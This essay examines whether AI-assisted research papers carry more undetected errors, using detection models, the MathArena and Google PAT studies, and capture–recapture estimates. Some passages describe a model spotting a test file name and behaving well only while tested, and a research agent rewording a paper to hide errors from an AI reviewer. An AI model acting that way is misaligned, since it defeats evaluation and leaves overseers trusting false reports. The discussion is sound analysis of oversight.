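Reviewers with little time have to decide which papers deserve a close look. The blog post *Academic Reviewing Is Not Fun Anymore* describes the shortcut its author used as a reviewer, "if it looks bad, it's probably bad." Now that nearly every manuscript reads well, that reviewer has to spend more time working out whether the method is any good.

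Losing bad writing as a cue can lower detectability even if the errors stay the same. Suppose 40 of 100 papers contain a serious error, and 24 of those 40 are badly written, as are 6 of the 60 sound papers. Reviewers have time to read 30 papers closely, and they skim the rest. A close reading catches the error in a flawed paper 80% of the time, and a skim catches it 20% of the time. If reviewers closely read the 30 badly written papers, they catch about 22 errors. If AI polishing makes all 100 papers read equally well, reviewers have to choose 30 at random and catch about 15 errors, so detectability falls from 56% to 38%.

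The best evidence that the cue is weakening comes from Kusumegi and colleagues, who found that complex writing, measured by sentence and word length, was a sign of higher quality in papers written without AI help but of lower quality in papers written with it. The reversal also appeared in 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR conference, where they measured quality by reviewers' scores rather than publication, and when they looked at promotional language instead of complexity. In principle, a reader who knew which papers had AI help could treat complex prose in them as a warning, but most readers don't know, and when both kinds of papers are mixed together the two patterns partly cancel out.

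However, this result doesn't show that reviewers miss more errors. Publication and review scores both reflect reviewers' opinions, and the reviewers thought less of AI-assisted papers with elaborate prose, so on average the prose seems not to have misled them. It may have made reviewing take longer, but the study did not measure that.

Signs of careless AI use don't last long. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that "delve", once a well-known sign of chatbot prose, was rare before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. Developers may have changed their models, or authors may have learned to delete the word.

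The same study also gives reason for caution about blaming AI for every change in how papers look. The share of computer science papers that follow a standard seven-section order rose from 1% to 19% over the period, but this trend began long before ChatGPT and did not change after its release. Bekkerman and colleagues also found that technical terms make up a growing share of papers' vocabulary, and they conclude that language models have not diluted science with slop. That conclusion goes too far, because technical vocabulary is a surface cue that a language model can supply whether or not the argument is sound.

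Advanced mathematics can impress readers in the same way. The physicist Steve Hsu based a paper in *Physics Letters B* on an idea from GPT-5. Jonathan Oppenheim criticised the paper and warned of results that look impressive because their formalism is sophisticated. Readers of *Theoretical Physics Slop* disagreed about how bad the paper was. One commenter, who had not studied it in detail, thought "nonsense" was too harsh. Another thought the word was accurate because the paper claimed to show one thing but used a criterion for something else. If the second commenter was right, every equation could be correct and the main claim would still lack support. This is a single disputed paper, though, and people published mistaken physics with impressive mathematics long before chatbots existed.

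Losing clumsy English as a warning sign may also be a good thing, because it often shows only that the author grew up speaking another language. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers posted more papers after they started using AI, and that the increase was largest among those with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43% to 89% depending on the archive. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), an analysis of 69,209 health informatics articles, concludes that AI-assisted writing is not simply a marker of lower quality. Reviewers who can no longer reject papers for their English may reject fewer sound ones. But Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may instead rely on an author's reputation or university, which would be just as unfair and might not find any more errors.

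### Errors unlike human ones

Experienced reviewers check whether the control group was comparable and the sample large enough because they know researchers often make mistakes there. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI agents will also make mistakes that no person would, and that reviewers will miss these because they won't think to look for them.

Their example is an agent that designs a test to find out whether a model is scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. The agent saves the test in a file called "scheming_test.py". If the model under test can see the file name, the name reveals the test's purpose, and the model can behave well until the test is over. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose such a name, and a reviewer who reads the paper would never see it. Renaming the file takes seconds once somebody notices the problem. The wording of the test could be a less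 obvious leak, since models can sometimes identify who wrote a text from small clues.

There are a few real cases of odd errors. One invented reference that İlter found combined a famous paper's correct identifier with made-up authors, a mistake that someone copying from a library catalogue would be unlikely to make. A commenter on *Theoretical Physics Slop* who had used GPT models for months complained that they guess at mathematics instead of calculating. Readers normally assume that an author who prints an intermediate result has worked it out, so they may not check it.

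None of this shows that unfamiliar errors are harder to catch on average. Some are easier to catch because they are absurd. Early chatbots' invented references were unlike anything an honest author would write, and once editors had heard of the problem, they knew what to check. Models also learn from human writing, so many of their mistakes are probably familiar ones. Researchers could test whether unfamiliar errors are harder to catch by giving the same reviewers a mixture of natural errors by people and by AI agents, matched for how much they damage a paper's claims. None of the studies described here made this comparison, and tests with planted errors are a poor substitute because they include only errors that someone thought of. Bowkis and colleagues themselves say that many of current models' errors are still relatively easy to catch.

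They also expect that AI systems will eventually produce arguments that people can't follow, for example because the arguments use unfamiliar concepts or rely on patterns in more data than anyone could read. The effect would depend on what reviewers do with such papers. If reviewers reject everything they can't follow, they keep out correct results along with the errors. If they accept these papers because the AI system has a good record, they catch none of the errors, and the undetected error rate equals the error frequency.

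In some fields, people can check a conclusion without understanding how an AI system reached it. A computer can verify a formal proof that no person could read, and an experiment can test a prediction from a theory that nobody understands. Where neither is possible, as in much research on whether AI systems are safe, reviewers would have to rely on the argument itself.

### Rare errors and tired reviewers

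A reviewer who has read dozens of sound papers in a row may stop expecting to find errors. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people who search images for something rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for targets in a simulated airport baggage screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the volunteers missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

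Professionals also show the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security officers, and in drivers watching for hazards. In North American breast screening, only three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

In this experiment, however, u = e(1 − d) fell as targets became rarer. When half the images had a target, people missed 7% of the targets, so 3.5% of all images had a missed target. When 1% of images had a target, people missed 30% of the targets, so 0.3% of all images had a missed target. The miss rate grew about fourfold, but targets became 50 times rarer, so misses per image fell by more than 90%.

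A smaller drop in frequency could in theory increase undetected errors, but only if the miss rate more than doubled each time targets became half as common. In Wolfe's experiment, it grew by a factor of about 1.3 per halving, assuming the factor was constant. But miss rates vary between people and tasks. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most a tenth of images. Missing 40% of targets at a frequency of 10% means overlooking one in 4% of images, slightly more than the 3.5% in Wolfe's condition with frequent targets. These figures come from different experiments, so they show only that an increase isn't ruled out.

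It is also uncertain how much of this applies to reading research papers. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that in some circumstances the effect comes from people getting so used to pressing the "nothing there" button that they press it too soon. Peer reviewers, by contrast, write a report over hours or days, and they usually expect to criticise something. Serious errors in AI-written papers are also probably much more common than one in 100, at least for now. A closer parallel might be someone who checks an AI assistant's output all day and approves almost all of it.

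Where the effect does occur, it is hard to remove. Wolfe's group later tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback on their answers, but this also increased false alarms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when these earned a larger reward than common ones, though frequency still mattered more than reward. Peer reviewers seldom get a reward for finding an error and rarely learn that they missed one.

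Workload is probably a bigger problem than rarity, because it can make errors harder to detect even if they don't become less frequent. At ACL Rolling Review, the number of submissions per reviewer rose by about a third between January and May 2026. If each reviewer spent the same total hours, each paper got about a quarter less time. If the chance of finding an error depends on reading time as it does in Lijo's model, a reviewer who used to catch 80% of serious errors would then catch about 70%. The miss rate would rise from 20% to about 30%, so the error frequency would have to fall by about a third to keep the number of missed errors the same.

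Bowkis and colleagues expect the same pressure wherever AI agents produce research faster than people can read it. Time limits may also have mattered in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. The judges in the reading task used their full three minutes, and some might have recognized a bad argument if they could have read the whole passage.

Reviewers can get some of this time back by handing routine work to software, such as looking up references or recalculating the numbers in a table. But if editors use AI tools to get through more papers with fewer people, reviewers may have no more time per paper than before. One physicist who commented on *Theoretical Physics Slop* had received AI-generated referee reports from a large publisher's journal, and suspected that the journal used them so it would need fewer human referees.

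### Better models also make better reviewers

All these mechanisms assume that reviewers stay the same or get worse. But the progress that improves AI authors also improves AI reviewers, and a small improvement in finding subtle errors can offset these mechanisms. In the last row of the first table, the better model makes 14 subtle errors, and reviewers miss 11.7 errors in total. If they caught 25% of the subtle errors instead of 20%, they would miss 11 in total, as many as with the old model. If they caught 40%, they would miss 8.9.

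AI reviewers also avoid some of the weaknesses of human ones. They don't get tired, and a journal that needs twice as many reviews can run the software twice as often. They can open every cited source and rerun the code if they have access and instructions to do so. Authors can also use them before submission, which lowers the error frequency itself.

But AI reviewers have weaknesses too. The title of a *Science News* article by Ananya (2026) describes one: *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. Several AI reviewers may also miss the same errors. And if developers train research agents to satisfy AI reviewers, the problem of training for approval returns. An agent could revise a paper until the reviewer raises no more objections, either by correcting the errors or by rewording the passages that revealed them. The reviewer would report fewer errors either way, but the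 paper would be more reliable only if the agent had corrected them.

We can't tell from the arithmetic which of these forces is stronger. To find out, researchers would have to give old and new models the same research tasks, have old and new reviewers check the resulting papers, and then check the papers more slowly and thoroughly to find which errors each combination of model and reviewer had let through.

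## Whether fewer reported errors mean less slop

Without such a comparison, editors and readers have to judge from the errors they happen to notice. Those errors have become much rarer in some places, and some observers expect slop to be a passing phase.

### The optimistic argument

*AI and Research Papers* (2026), a January blog post by the theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes four phases of AI use in paper writing. In the slop phase, AI does more harm than good because it makes up facts and citations. In the verification phase, AI checks people's writing. In the collaborative phase, people and AI write papers together, and in the generation phase, AI writes the whole text from a researcher's sketch of the proof. Fortnow expected 2026 to be the year of verification, with some conferences and journals starting to require an AI review alongside the human one.

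Fortnow also warns, however, that the slop phase is not fully over and that researchers may come to trust AI output more than they should. He compares this trust to the way researchers in the 1980s stopped worrying about the typesetting program LaTeX and let it format their papers. But a false lemma is harder to notice than a badly formatted page because it looks like a true one.

In July 2026, Zhao Bin of Fudan University made a more combative version of the argument in Huxiu's *批驳Science主编最近对AI认识的10个角度* (2026), which raises ten objections to "AI in scientific publishing: Slower, worse, and more expensive", an editorial by Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*. Zhao accepts that invented references and heavier workloads for reviewers are real problems, but calls them growing pains, like spam in the early years of the internet, and accuses Thorp of treating AI's current faults as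 permanent.

The best evidence for optimism comes from open-source software. Maintainers, the people who look after a program's code, used to complain about worthless AI-written reports of security flaws. In 2026, many said the reports had become good.

Put together, the optimistic argument has four steps:

1. Reviewers report fewer errors in AI-assisted work than they used to.
2. They catch about the same share of errors as before.
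3. Therefore the work contains fewer errors.
4. Therefore slop is disappearing.

Neither Fortnow nor Zhao Bin lays out the argument this way, but anyone who infers less slop from fewer complaints needs all four steps. The third follows from the first two. Without false alarms, the reported error rate is e × d, so if it falls while d stays the same, e must have fallen. The fourth step holds only if slop consists mainly of errors.

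### Whether reported errors are falling

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data. On 1 February 2026, the project closed its bug bounty, which paid people for finding security flaws, because it had received so many junk reports. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and almost all of them involved AI. Yet about 15% to 16% described a confirmed vulnerability, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the surge in junk reports. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend.

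Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, quoted in Willison (2026), dated the change to around early March and called the new reports good and real. Closing the bounty may have discouraged people who were only after the money, but in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg mainly credits better tools, and maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js confirm the trend.

Reports of bad research haven't fallen in the same way. Invented references, the easiest kind of error to count, were still becoming more common in biomedical papers in early 2026. Kevin Munger, a journal editor, wrote in December that the crisis in peer review had gone from "impending" to "present". In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, Munger (2026) describes being asked by three reputable journals in two months to review papers that were largely or substantially AI-written. None of the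 three papers fully disclosed AI use, and the editors declined to act on this. Munger recognised the AI writing by its style, so the account is evidence of AI writing and poor enforcement, but not of a particular error rate.

Reported errors have fallen in security reports and for some kinds of error in some journals, but not in research in general. Where they have fallen, there may be fewer errors, or reviewers may be catching a smaller share of them.

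### Why a bug report is easier to check

Good bug reports come with a reproducer, a script or input file that makes the program fail. A maintainer runs it to see whether the program fails. This works equally well whether an expert wrote the report or a chatbot made it up, so maintainers catch nearly all false claims that a program crashes (d is close to 100%). If they find fewer such claims, people are sending fewer of them.

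Most research papers have nothing comparable. To check a claim that a teaching method improves exam results, a reviewer would have to repeat the trial. Rerunning the code shows that the data produce the reported numbers, but not that the data are genuine or that the analysis answers the question. Saunders (2026) argues in *Anyone Can Make Knowledge Now, but Who Can Answer for It?* that AI has made checking easier mostly where a machine can test a claim against something definite.

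Another difference is that one example can prove a bug report, since a bug report is a claim that at least one failure exists. A theorem, or a claim that a method works, usually covers many cases, so one example can refute it but not prove it.

A refutation can be simple enough for anyone to check in a few minutes, as with Bianchi and colleagues' graph theorem. The theorem said that a certain method never gives two different graphs the same final representation. The human reader who checked the AI's objection found a counterexample with two unconnected nodes per graph. The nodes start with the values 0 and 2 in one graph and 1 and 3 in the other. One step of the method can swap 0 with 1 and 2 with 3 without breaking the theorem's conditions. The method then pools the old and new values, so both graphs end up with 0, 1, 2 and 3. The theorem is therefore false as stated, not just badly proved.

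*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes the same asymmetry. Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician, used AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real. Each flag took little time to confirm, whereas certifying every proof in a single paper could take weeks. Castillo-Ramirez doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

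AI can therefore make reports of errors as trustworthy as reports of bugs without making it much easier to establish that a paper is right. Even for software, the reports are less reliable where they require judgement. In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, Linux's creator, said AI-assisted reports had made the kernel's security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable. According to the kernel's documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026), most bugs reported to the security team are ordinary bugs. They are real, but the people who report them misjudge whether an attacker could exploit them, and a reproducer doesn't show whether one could. In a research paper, much more depends on this kind of judgement.

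### Whether reviewers catch a steady share

The share of errors caught can fall as models improve, because easy errors disappear first or because training makes the remaining ones more persuasive. *LLMs and the work of science* (Bresnahan, 2026) summarises a recent essay by Anna Wexler, who worries that overworked reviewers are receiving manuscripts whose fluent prose can hide weak reasoning.

Some of the optimists' evidence could also mean that readers are catching a smaller share of errors. Zhao Bin says that three years ago anyone could tell at a glance that an AI had written a paper, whereas now it takes a professional reviewer, and presents this as progress. The change probably does reflect better writing, but readers would find the papers just as hard to recognise if they contained as many false claims as before.

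Zhao Bin and Thorp also disagree about whether AI's errors will go away. According to Huxiu, the editorial cites an argument that errors will persist as long as researchers use language models, because the models work by probability and not by logic. Zhao Bin replies that brains work by probability too, and that models can now use tools and have their output checked. Neither argument settles whether published research is getting better or worse, because errors could persist forever at a tiny rate, or become rarer each year while reviewers miss a growing share of them.

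Zhao Bin's criticism of the editorial's lack of data is stronger. Zhao Bin asks how many more papers *Science* now rejects because of AI, how many of those rejections are wrong, and how many fraudulent papers have got through. The journal could count its rejections, but it can't count the frauds its reviewers didn't notice. Both Thorp and the optimists need that number to support their views.

### The MathArena study

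A study from October 2026 shows how hard it is to interpret a fall in reported errors. Researchers at MathArena, a project that tests AI on mathematics, had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from arXiv papers and look for explicit counterexamples. After a verification step, each counterexample was graded for severity. Tim Gehrunger, one of the researchers, describes the work in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026).

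| Result | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Edge: the wording has a gap, but the intent is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |

The share of papers with a reported major error fell by three-quarters, from 5.95% of the older papers (39 of 656) to 1.46% of the recent ones (only 2 of 137). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.3% to 8.0% for the older papers and from about 0.2% to 5.2% for the recent ones. If the rate had stayed at 5.95%, the model would have reported about eight major errors in the 137 recent papers, and the chance of two or fewer would have been about 1%. The fall is therefore probably real, but it may be much smaller than three-quarters. The other rows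 are based on more papers and show the same trend. The model found a counterexample of some kind in 64% of the older papers and 39% of the recent ones.

Gehrunger offers two explanations for why fewer errors were reported. The more likely one is that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found, as colleagues say they do. The other is that more of the recent work is partly AI-generated, and errors in AI-generated arguments may be harder for a model to spot. In August and September, more than a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged using AI.

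The third explanation, the optimistic one, is that mathematicians, with or without AI, now make fewer errors. The table below uses invented numbers to show that each of the three explanations can account for a fall in the reported error rate from 6% to 1.5%. The checker looked at papers that were already public, so finding errors did not stop anyone from reading those papers.

| | Papers with a serious error (e) | Share of these the checker catches (d) | Reported errors (e × d) | Errors the checker misses |
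|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 60% | 6% | 4% |
| Authors make fewer errors | 2.5% | 60% | 1.5% | 1% |
| Errors become harder to find | 10% | 15% | 1.5% | 8.5% |
| Three-quarters of authors run the same checker first | 5.5% | 27% | 1.5% | 4% |

In the last row, the checker can detect errors in 6% of papers and can't detect those in another 4%. Three-quarters of the authors run it and fix what it finds, which lowers the detectable share to 1.5%. The undetectable 4% remains, so the total share of flawed papers falls from 10% to 5.5%. This is a real improvement for readers, but someone who looked only at the reported rate would think the share of flawed papers had fallen by three-quarters.

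The data give some reason to doubt that harder-to-find errors explain the whole fall in the share of papers with a counterexample. If a quarter of the recent papers had used AI and the checker could find nothing wrong in any of them, the share would have fallen from 64% to 48%, but it fell to 39%. Either many more authors used AI than said so, or something besides hidden errors contributed.

Checking by authors explains the figures more easily. If just half of them had run the same checker, the major-error rate would have fallen to about 3%, and the chance of finding two or fewer major errors in 137 papers would be about one in five. The drop is also steepest for major errors and smallest for gaps in wording, as expected if authors fix errors that threaten their theorems and leave minor ones. But a genuine fall in errors could look similar, and two major errors are too few to establish a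 pattern.

The older papers may also be easier for the model to check. If its training data included corrections or discussions of them, it would find their errors more often than errors in papers from the past few weeks.

All these figures cover only false theorems, because a search for counterexamples can't find an invalid proof of a true theorem. Castillo-Ramirez, who co-wrote a 2023 paper, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol check it, and the model found that the proof of Theorem 17 described some of the objects involved incorrectly. The theorem still seems to hold. If it does, it has no counterexample, and a study like MathArena's would have counted it as sound.

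### Checking before submission

The best evidence that authors now remove serious errors before anyone else sees them comes from two Google trials. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes PAT, a system that Google offered to authors submitting to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and ICML, a large machine-learning conference. PAT reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. Only the submitting authors saw its reports, which they received days to weeks before the deadline.

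A model run once on a whole paper may run out of room to reason about every proof. Running it many times produces too many false alarms. If each run lists ten problems and has a 10% chance of finding a critical one, ten runs leave the author with about 100 problems to read, and on average one is critical. PAT instead divides the paper into overlapping parts by theme and gives the harder parts more computing time. Separate agents review each part with the whole paper as context, and a final agent merges their reports, removes duplicates and searches the web for signs that a model has made something up.

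In a survey after the trials, 11.6% of the 124 STOC authors who answered and 35.4% of the 733 ICML authors said PAT had found a problem in their theoretical results that took more than an hour to fix. One author described an "embarrassingly simple bug" that the team had missed for months. Fixing it meant changing or adding seven to eight pages. Jayaram and colleagues point out that STOC's reviewers rarely check proofs in full, so many of these errors would probably have survived review.

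These percentages come from a survey with 857 responses, so they aren't error rates for all submissions. Authors for whom PAT had caught an embarrassing error may also have been more likely to respond. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) describes the 35.4% as a share of theory-paper authors, while Jayaram and colleagues apply it to all the ICML respondents. Still, an author rewriting a proof because it was wrong is better evidence of an error than a model flagging it. Pre-submission checks have clearly kept some serious errors out of the literature.

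The number of errors that remain is much less certain. Jayaram and colleagues tested PAT on 29 errors in equations and proofs from SPOT, the collection of errors that led to corrections or retractions. PAT found 26 of them (89.7%), while a single run of the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 16 (55.2%). With only 29 errors, the 95% interval for PAT's detection rate runs from about 73% to 98%. The corrections and retractions are also public, so some of them may have been in the model's training data.

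The researchers compare these results with the best model's 21.1% in the original SPOT test, but acknowledge that their grading was more lenient about wording. The 21.1% also covered every kind of error. The same older model found 62.6% of the faulty equations and proofs in four attempts, so the comparison overstates progress on this kind of error.

False alarms are less of a problem before submission than after it. Only 55.8% of the STOC respondents and 64.8% of the ICML respondents rated the feedback as mostly or entirely grounded in fact, yet more than 90% of each group found it helpful. An author who knows the proof can quickly dismiss a mistaken objection, while an editor might have to send it to an expert.

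The checks also take time and money. In *Hating and loving AI in 2026*, Thorp says that AI tools improve papers in *Science*, for instance by catching altered images, but that the journal has to license the software and pay people to analyse its reports and deal with the problems it finds. This is consistent with the trial results, since better checking can reduce errors and still make publishing slower and more expensive. Thorp and the optimists may therefore both be partly right.

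### From fewer errors to less slop

Slop could increase even if the optimists are right that AI-assisted papers contain fewer errors, because a paper can be correct but worthless. A correct proof of something nobody wanted to know would pass a search for counterexamples.

The error rate can fall while the amount of slop grows. If six of 100 papers have a major error, adding 300 correct but pointless papers lowers the error rate from 6% to 1.5%, the same fall as in the examples above. Nobody has become more careful, and readers have 300 more papers to sort through. This can't explain the MathArena result, because the number of mathematics papers did not quadruple in two months.

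The philosopher of science Eamon Duede has argued that easier writing will lead researchers to publish less important results. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) describes a researcher who heard this argument in a talk and saw an opportunity in it. The researcher used eight prompts to produce a paper about a theorem they had proved but never written up. The AI relied on an unproved assumption in a corollary, and the researcher noticed and had it corrected. The resulting paper made a known result available to others, which is not slop by most definitions. But the researcher caught the error because they already understood the theorem. Someone who asks for a hundred papers on unfamiliar topics can't check them this way.

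The same researcher suggests that AI can help readers sort through the extra papers. If AI can pick out the few that matter to a particular reader, low-quality papers will do less harm, but to do that it has to judge importance as well as correctness.

Some institutions evidently don't believe the problem is going away. *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* (Cutts, 2026) reports that an important paper-sharing site now accepts no more than two submissions a month because it receives so much AI slop. This cap limits the number of papers whether or not they contain errors.

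### The opposite mistake

People who believe that research is getting worse can misread the figures in the same way. Suppose 10% of papers contain a serious error every year. An auditor who runs a model once on each paper and catches 55% of the errors will report them in 5.5% of papers. If the auditor switches to a system like PAT the next year and catches 90%, the reported rate rises to 9%, even though the papers are no worse and the share with a missed error has fallen from 4.5% to 1%.

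Software maintainers face this question. In *Significant raise of reports*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, rgmoore (2026) quotes a message suggesting that people may now be reporting bugs faster than programmers write them, so that the surge in reports is clearing a long backlog. If so, a record number of reports would mean that the software is getting safer. rgmoore adds that this works only if programmers check new code just as thoroughly before they add it.

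Bianchi and colleagues used the same GPT-5 checker on papers from every year, so better checking tools can't explain the rise from 3.8 mistakes per NeurIPS paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. They consider the upward trend robust. But the same checker can find mistakes more easily in some papers than in others, and their test with planted errors did not give separate results for each year. If papers in both years had eight real mistakes each, a catch rate that rose from about 48% to 74% would produce the same averages. Such a large rise in the catch rate seems unlikely, and papers probably do contain more mistakes now, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

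Retraction counts are harder still to interpret. A journal retracts a paper only after someone has noticed a fault, reported it and persuaded the editors to act, often years after publication. Castillo-Ramirez says that journals rarely publish even corrections, and that many mistakes known to experts are never reported in print. Suppose journals now retract 2 in every 100 seriously flawed papers, and readers with AI checkers raise this to 6. Retractions would triple even though the papers were no worse. Also, many retractions are for misconduct such as plagiarism, which can increase without a change in how often honest researchers make errors.

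A reported problem should count as an error only after someone has confirmed it. *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* (Kelkar, 2026) describes an anonymous audit of papers by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman. The audit appeared shortly before the US midterm elections. Two AI agents tried to replicate the papers' analyses, and a third checked the results. The audit concluded that the papers had a number of problems, but its author didn't share the data or code needed to check it. Zucman called it a hit job. Now that anyone can audit a famous researcher's papers cheaply, there will be more audits like this. Counting every problem they report as an error would make research look worse, regardless of how many of the reports turn out to be right.

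### Evidence that would support the optimists

A much more thorough check of the papers in which the model found no major error could help distinguish between the explanations for the MathArena result. With the invented numbers above, checking the 137 recent papers this way should turn up about one more serious error if authors now make fewer, five or six if they have been running the same checker, and twelve if the errors have become harder to find. Finding only about one would be strong evidence that authors now make fewer serious errors, provided the check could find the kinds of error GPT-6.1 Sol misses. More copies of the same model would probably miss them again, so the check would need experts or a very different method.

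Knowing which authors checked their work before posting, and with what tools, would also help. If reported errors fell just as much among authors who had not used AI for checking, those authors would probably be making fewer errors to begin with. A simple survey could collect this information, though authors may not remember or admit what they did.

Formal proofs would make reported errors easier to interpret, because checking them catches nearly every invalid step. Fortnow expected that authors wouldn't have to provide them for a while, because many theorems are hard even to state in a formal language. But many of the results in OpenAI's October manuscripts already came with formal proofs. If this becomes normal, a fall in rejected proofs will mean that authors are submitting fewer bad ones, much as a fall in false bug reports does for software.

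To show that slop is disappearing too, optimists would need evidence about the papers' value as well as their correctness. One test would be to give experts a random sample of each year's papers, with dates and authors' names removed, and ask which ones they would have wanted to read. For readers to face less slop each year, the share of worthless papers would have to fall faster than the total number of papers grows.

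## How to estimate the errors nobody found

Researchers can't count the serious errors that reviewers missed, but they can estimate the number. They can plant errors and see how many of them reviewers find, compare the findings of two reviewers, examine a random sample of papers in depth, or wait for later research to expose mistakes. Each method depends on an assumption about the missed errors, and if that assumption is wrong, the estimate can be far too low.

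### Planting errors

A planted-error test can also show roughly how many real errors reviewers missed, provided the reviewers don't know which errors are planted. Suppose they find 14 of 20 planted errors, or 70%, and also report 21 real errors, which the editor confirms. If they caught 70% of the real errors too, the papers contained 21 / 0.7 = 30 real errors, and the reviewers missed 9.

The 70% is uncertain because the editor planted only 20 errors. The 95% interval runs from about 46% to 88%, so the number of missed errors could be between 3 and 25. If the editor plants 200 errors and reviewers find 140, that range narrows to between about 7 and 12.

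Planting more errors doesn't correct the estimate if real errors are harder to find than planted ones. If reviewers catch 70% of planted errors but only 35% of real ones, and they found 21 real errors, then the papers contained 21 / 0.35 = 60 real errors and the reviewers missed 39. The results wouldn't show this difference, because reviewers would still find 70% of the planted errors.

The bias can also go the other way. *FLAWS* excluded planted errors that were too easy to find, so an estimate based on the rest could be too high. Zubeldia and colleagues put only four errors in each altered copy to keep the number close to what a typical paper contains, but they warn that their types of error may not match the mix in real papers. Editors could reduce the problem by planting copies of mistakes that real authors have made, such as those that led to corrections, although these would still include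 only mistakes that somebody noticed.

Catch rates also differ between types of error. Litvak suggests running the best AI reviewer, or all the reviewers together, on ordinary papers, sorting the errors they find by type, and dividing the count for each type by its catch rate. If reviewers catch only 10% of some type, the estimated total for that type is ten times the number they find.

Suppose checkers find 16 faulty calculations, which they catch 80% of the time, and 3 missing disclosures, which they catch 10% of the time. Dividing each count by its catch rate gives an estimate of 16 / 0.8 = 20 faulty calculations and 3 / 0.1 = 30 missing disclosures. Missing disclosures are therefore probably more common, even though the checkers found fewer of them. Litvak wants these estimates so that a test of AI reviewers can give more weight to the errors that are common in real papers.

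As Litvak acknowledges, the method fails when reviewers catch no errors of a given type. It divides the number of errors found by the catch rate, and when both are 0, the result could be any number. Litvak's own test included omissions that none of the eleven systems caught.

Very low catch rates are almost as bad. If the 10% comes from one catch in ten planted errors, the true rate could be from about 0.3% to 45%, and the 3 missing disclosures found could mean a true total as low as 7 or above 1,000. Litvak's 100 errors come from a list of 62 types, an average of fewer than two per type, which is far too few for this calculation. Dividing by a low catch rate also magnifies false alarms, since at 10% each one adds ten errors to the estimate.

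### Comparing two reviewers

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the fish in one catch, releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same calculation, called capture–recapture, works for errors and doesn't require planting any.

Two reviewers read the same papers independently, and an editor confirms their findings and works out which ones describe the same error. Suppose one reviewer finds 30 errors, the other finds 20, and 12 errors are on both lists. The first reviewer caught 12 of the second's 20 errors, or 60%. If that reviewer also caught 60% of all errors, the total is 30 / 0.6 = 50. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the number of errors both reviewers found, here 30 × 20 / 12. Together the reviewers found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 errors, so by this estimate they missed 12.

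Small numbers make this estimate imprecise too. If there are really 50 errors, the overlap could easily range from 9 to 15 by chance, which would put the estimate between 40 and 67. False alarms raise the estimate because two reviewers seldom imagine the same error. If each list also contained ten false alarms that the editor missed, the estimate would be 40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

The calculation assumes that an error one reviewer missed is no harder for the other to find. If the papers contain another 30 errors that neither reviewer can see, both lists and their overlap stay the same, so the estimate is still 50. But the true total is 80, and the reviewers missed 42 errors instead of 12.

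The estimate can also be too low even when reviewers have no blind spots in common, because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose there are 40 easy errors, which each of two reviewers has a 75% chance of catching, and 40 hard ones, which each has a 25% chance of catching. On average, each reviewer finds 40 errors, including 25 that the other also finds. The estimate is 40 × 40 / 25 = 64, but there are actually 80 errors.

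If the reviewers have different specialities, the estimate tends to be too high. When one checks mostly proofs and the other mostly statistics, they may find 30 and 20 errors with only 3 in common, and the formula gives an estimate of 200 errors in total.

### Whether AI reviewers share blind spots

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how similar the mistakes of different language models are. They build on a measure called error consistency:

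k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance given their accuracies. A k of 0 means the models agree only as often as chance predicts, and a k of 1 means they are both right or both wrong on every question.

The same measure shows how badly shared mistakes can distort capture–recapture. Suppose two AI reviewers each catch 60 of 100 real errors. If they catch errors independently, they both catch the same 36 and both miss the same 16. They agree on 52 errors, so c_exp is 0.52, and the capture–recapture estimate is correct: 60 × 60 / 36 = 100.

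Now suppose that both reviewers catch the same 48 errors and miss the same 28. They agree on 76 errors, so k = (0.76 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.5. The estimate falls to 60 × 60 / 48 = 75. Since the reviewers found 72 different errors between them, an editor would conclude that they missed 3, when they actually missed 28.

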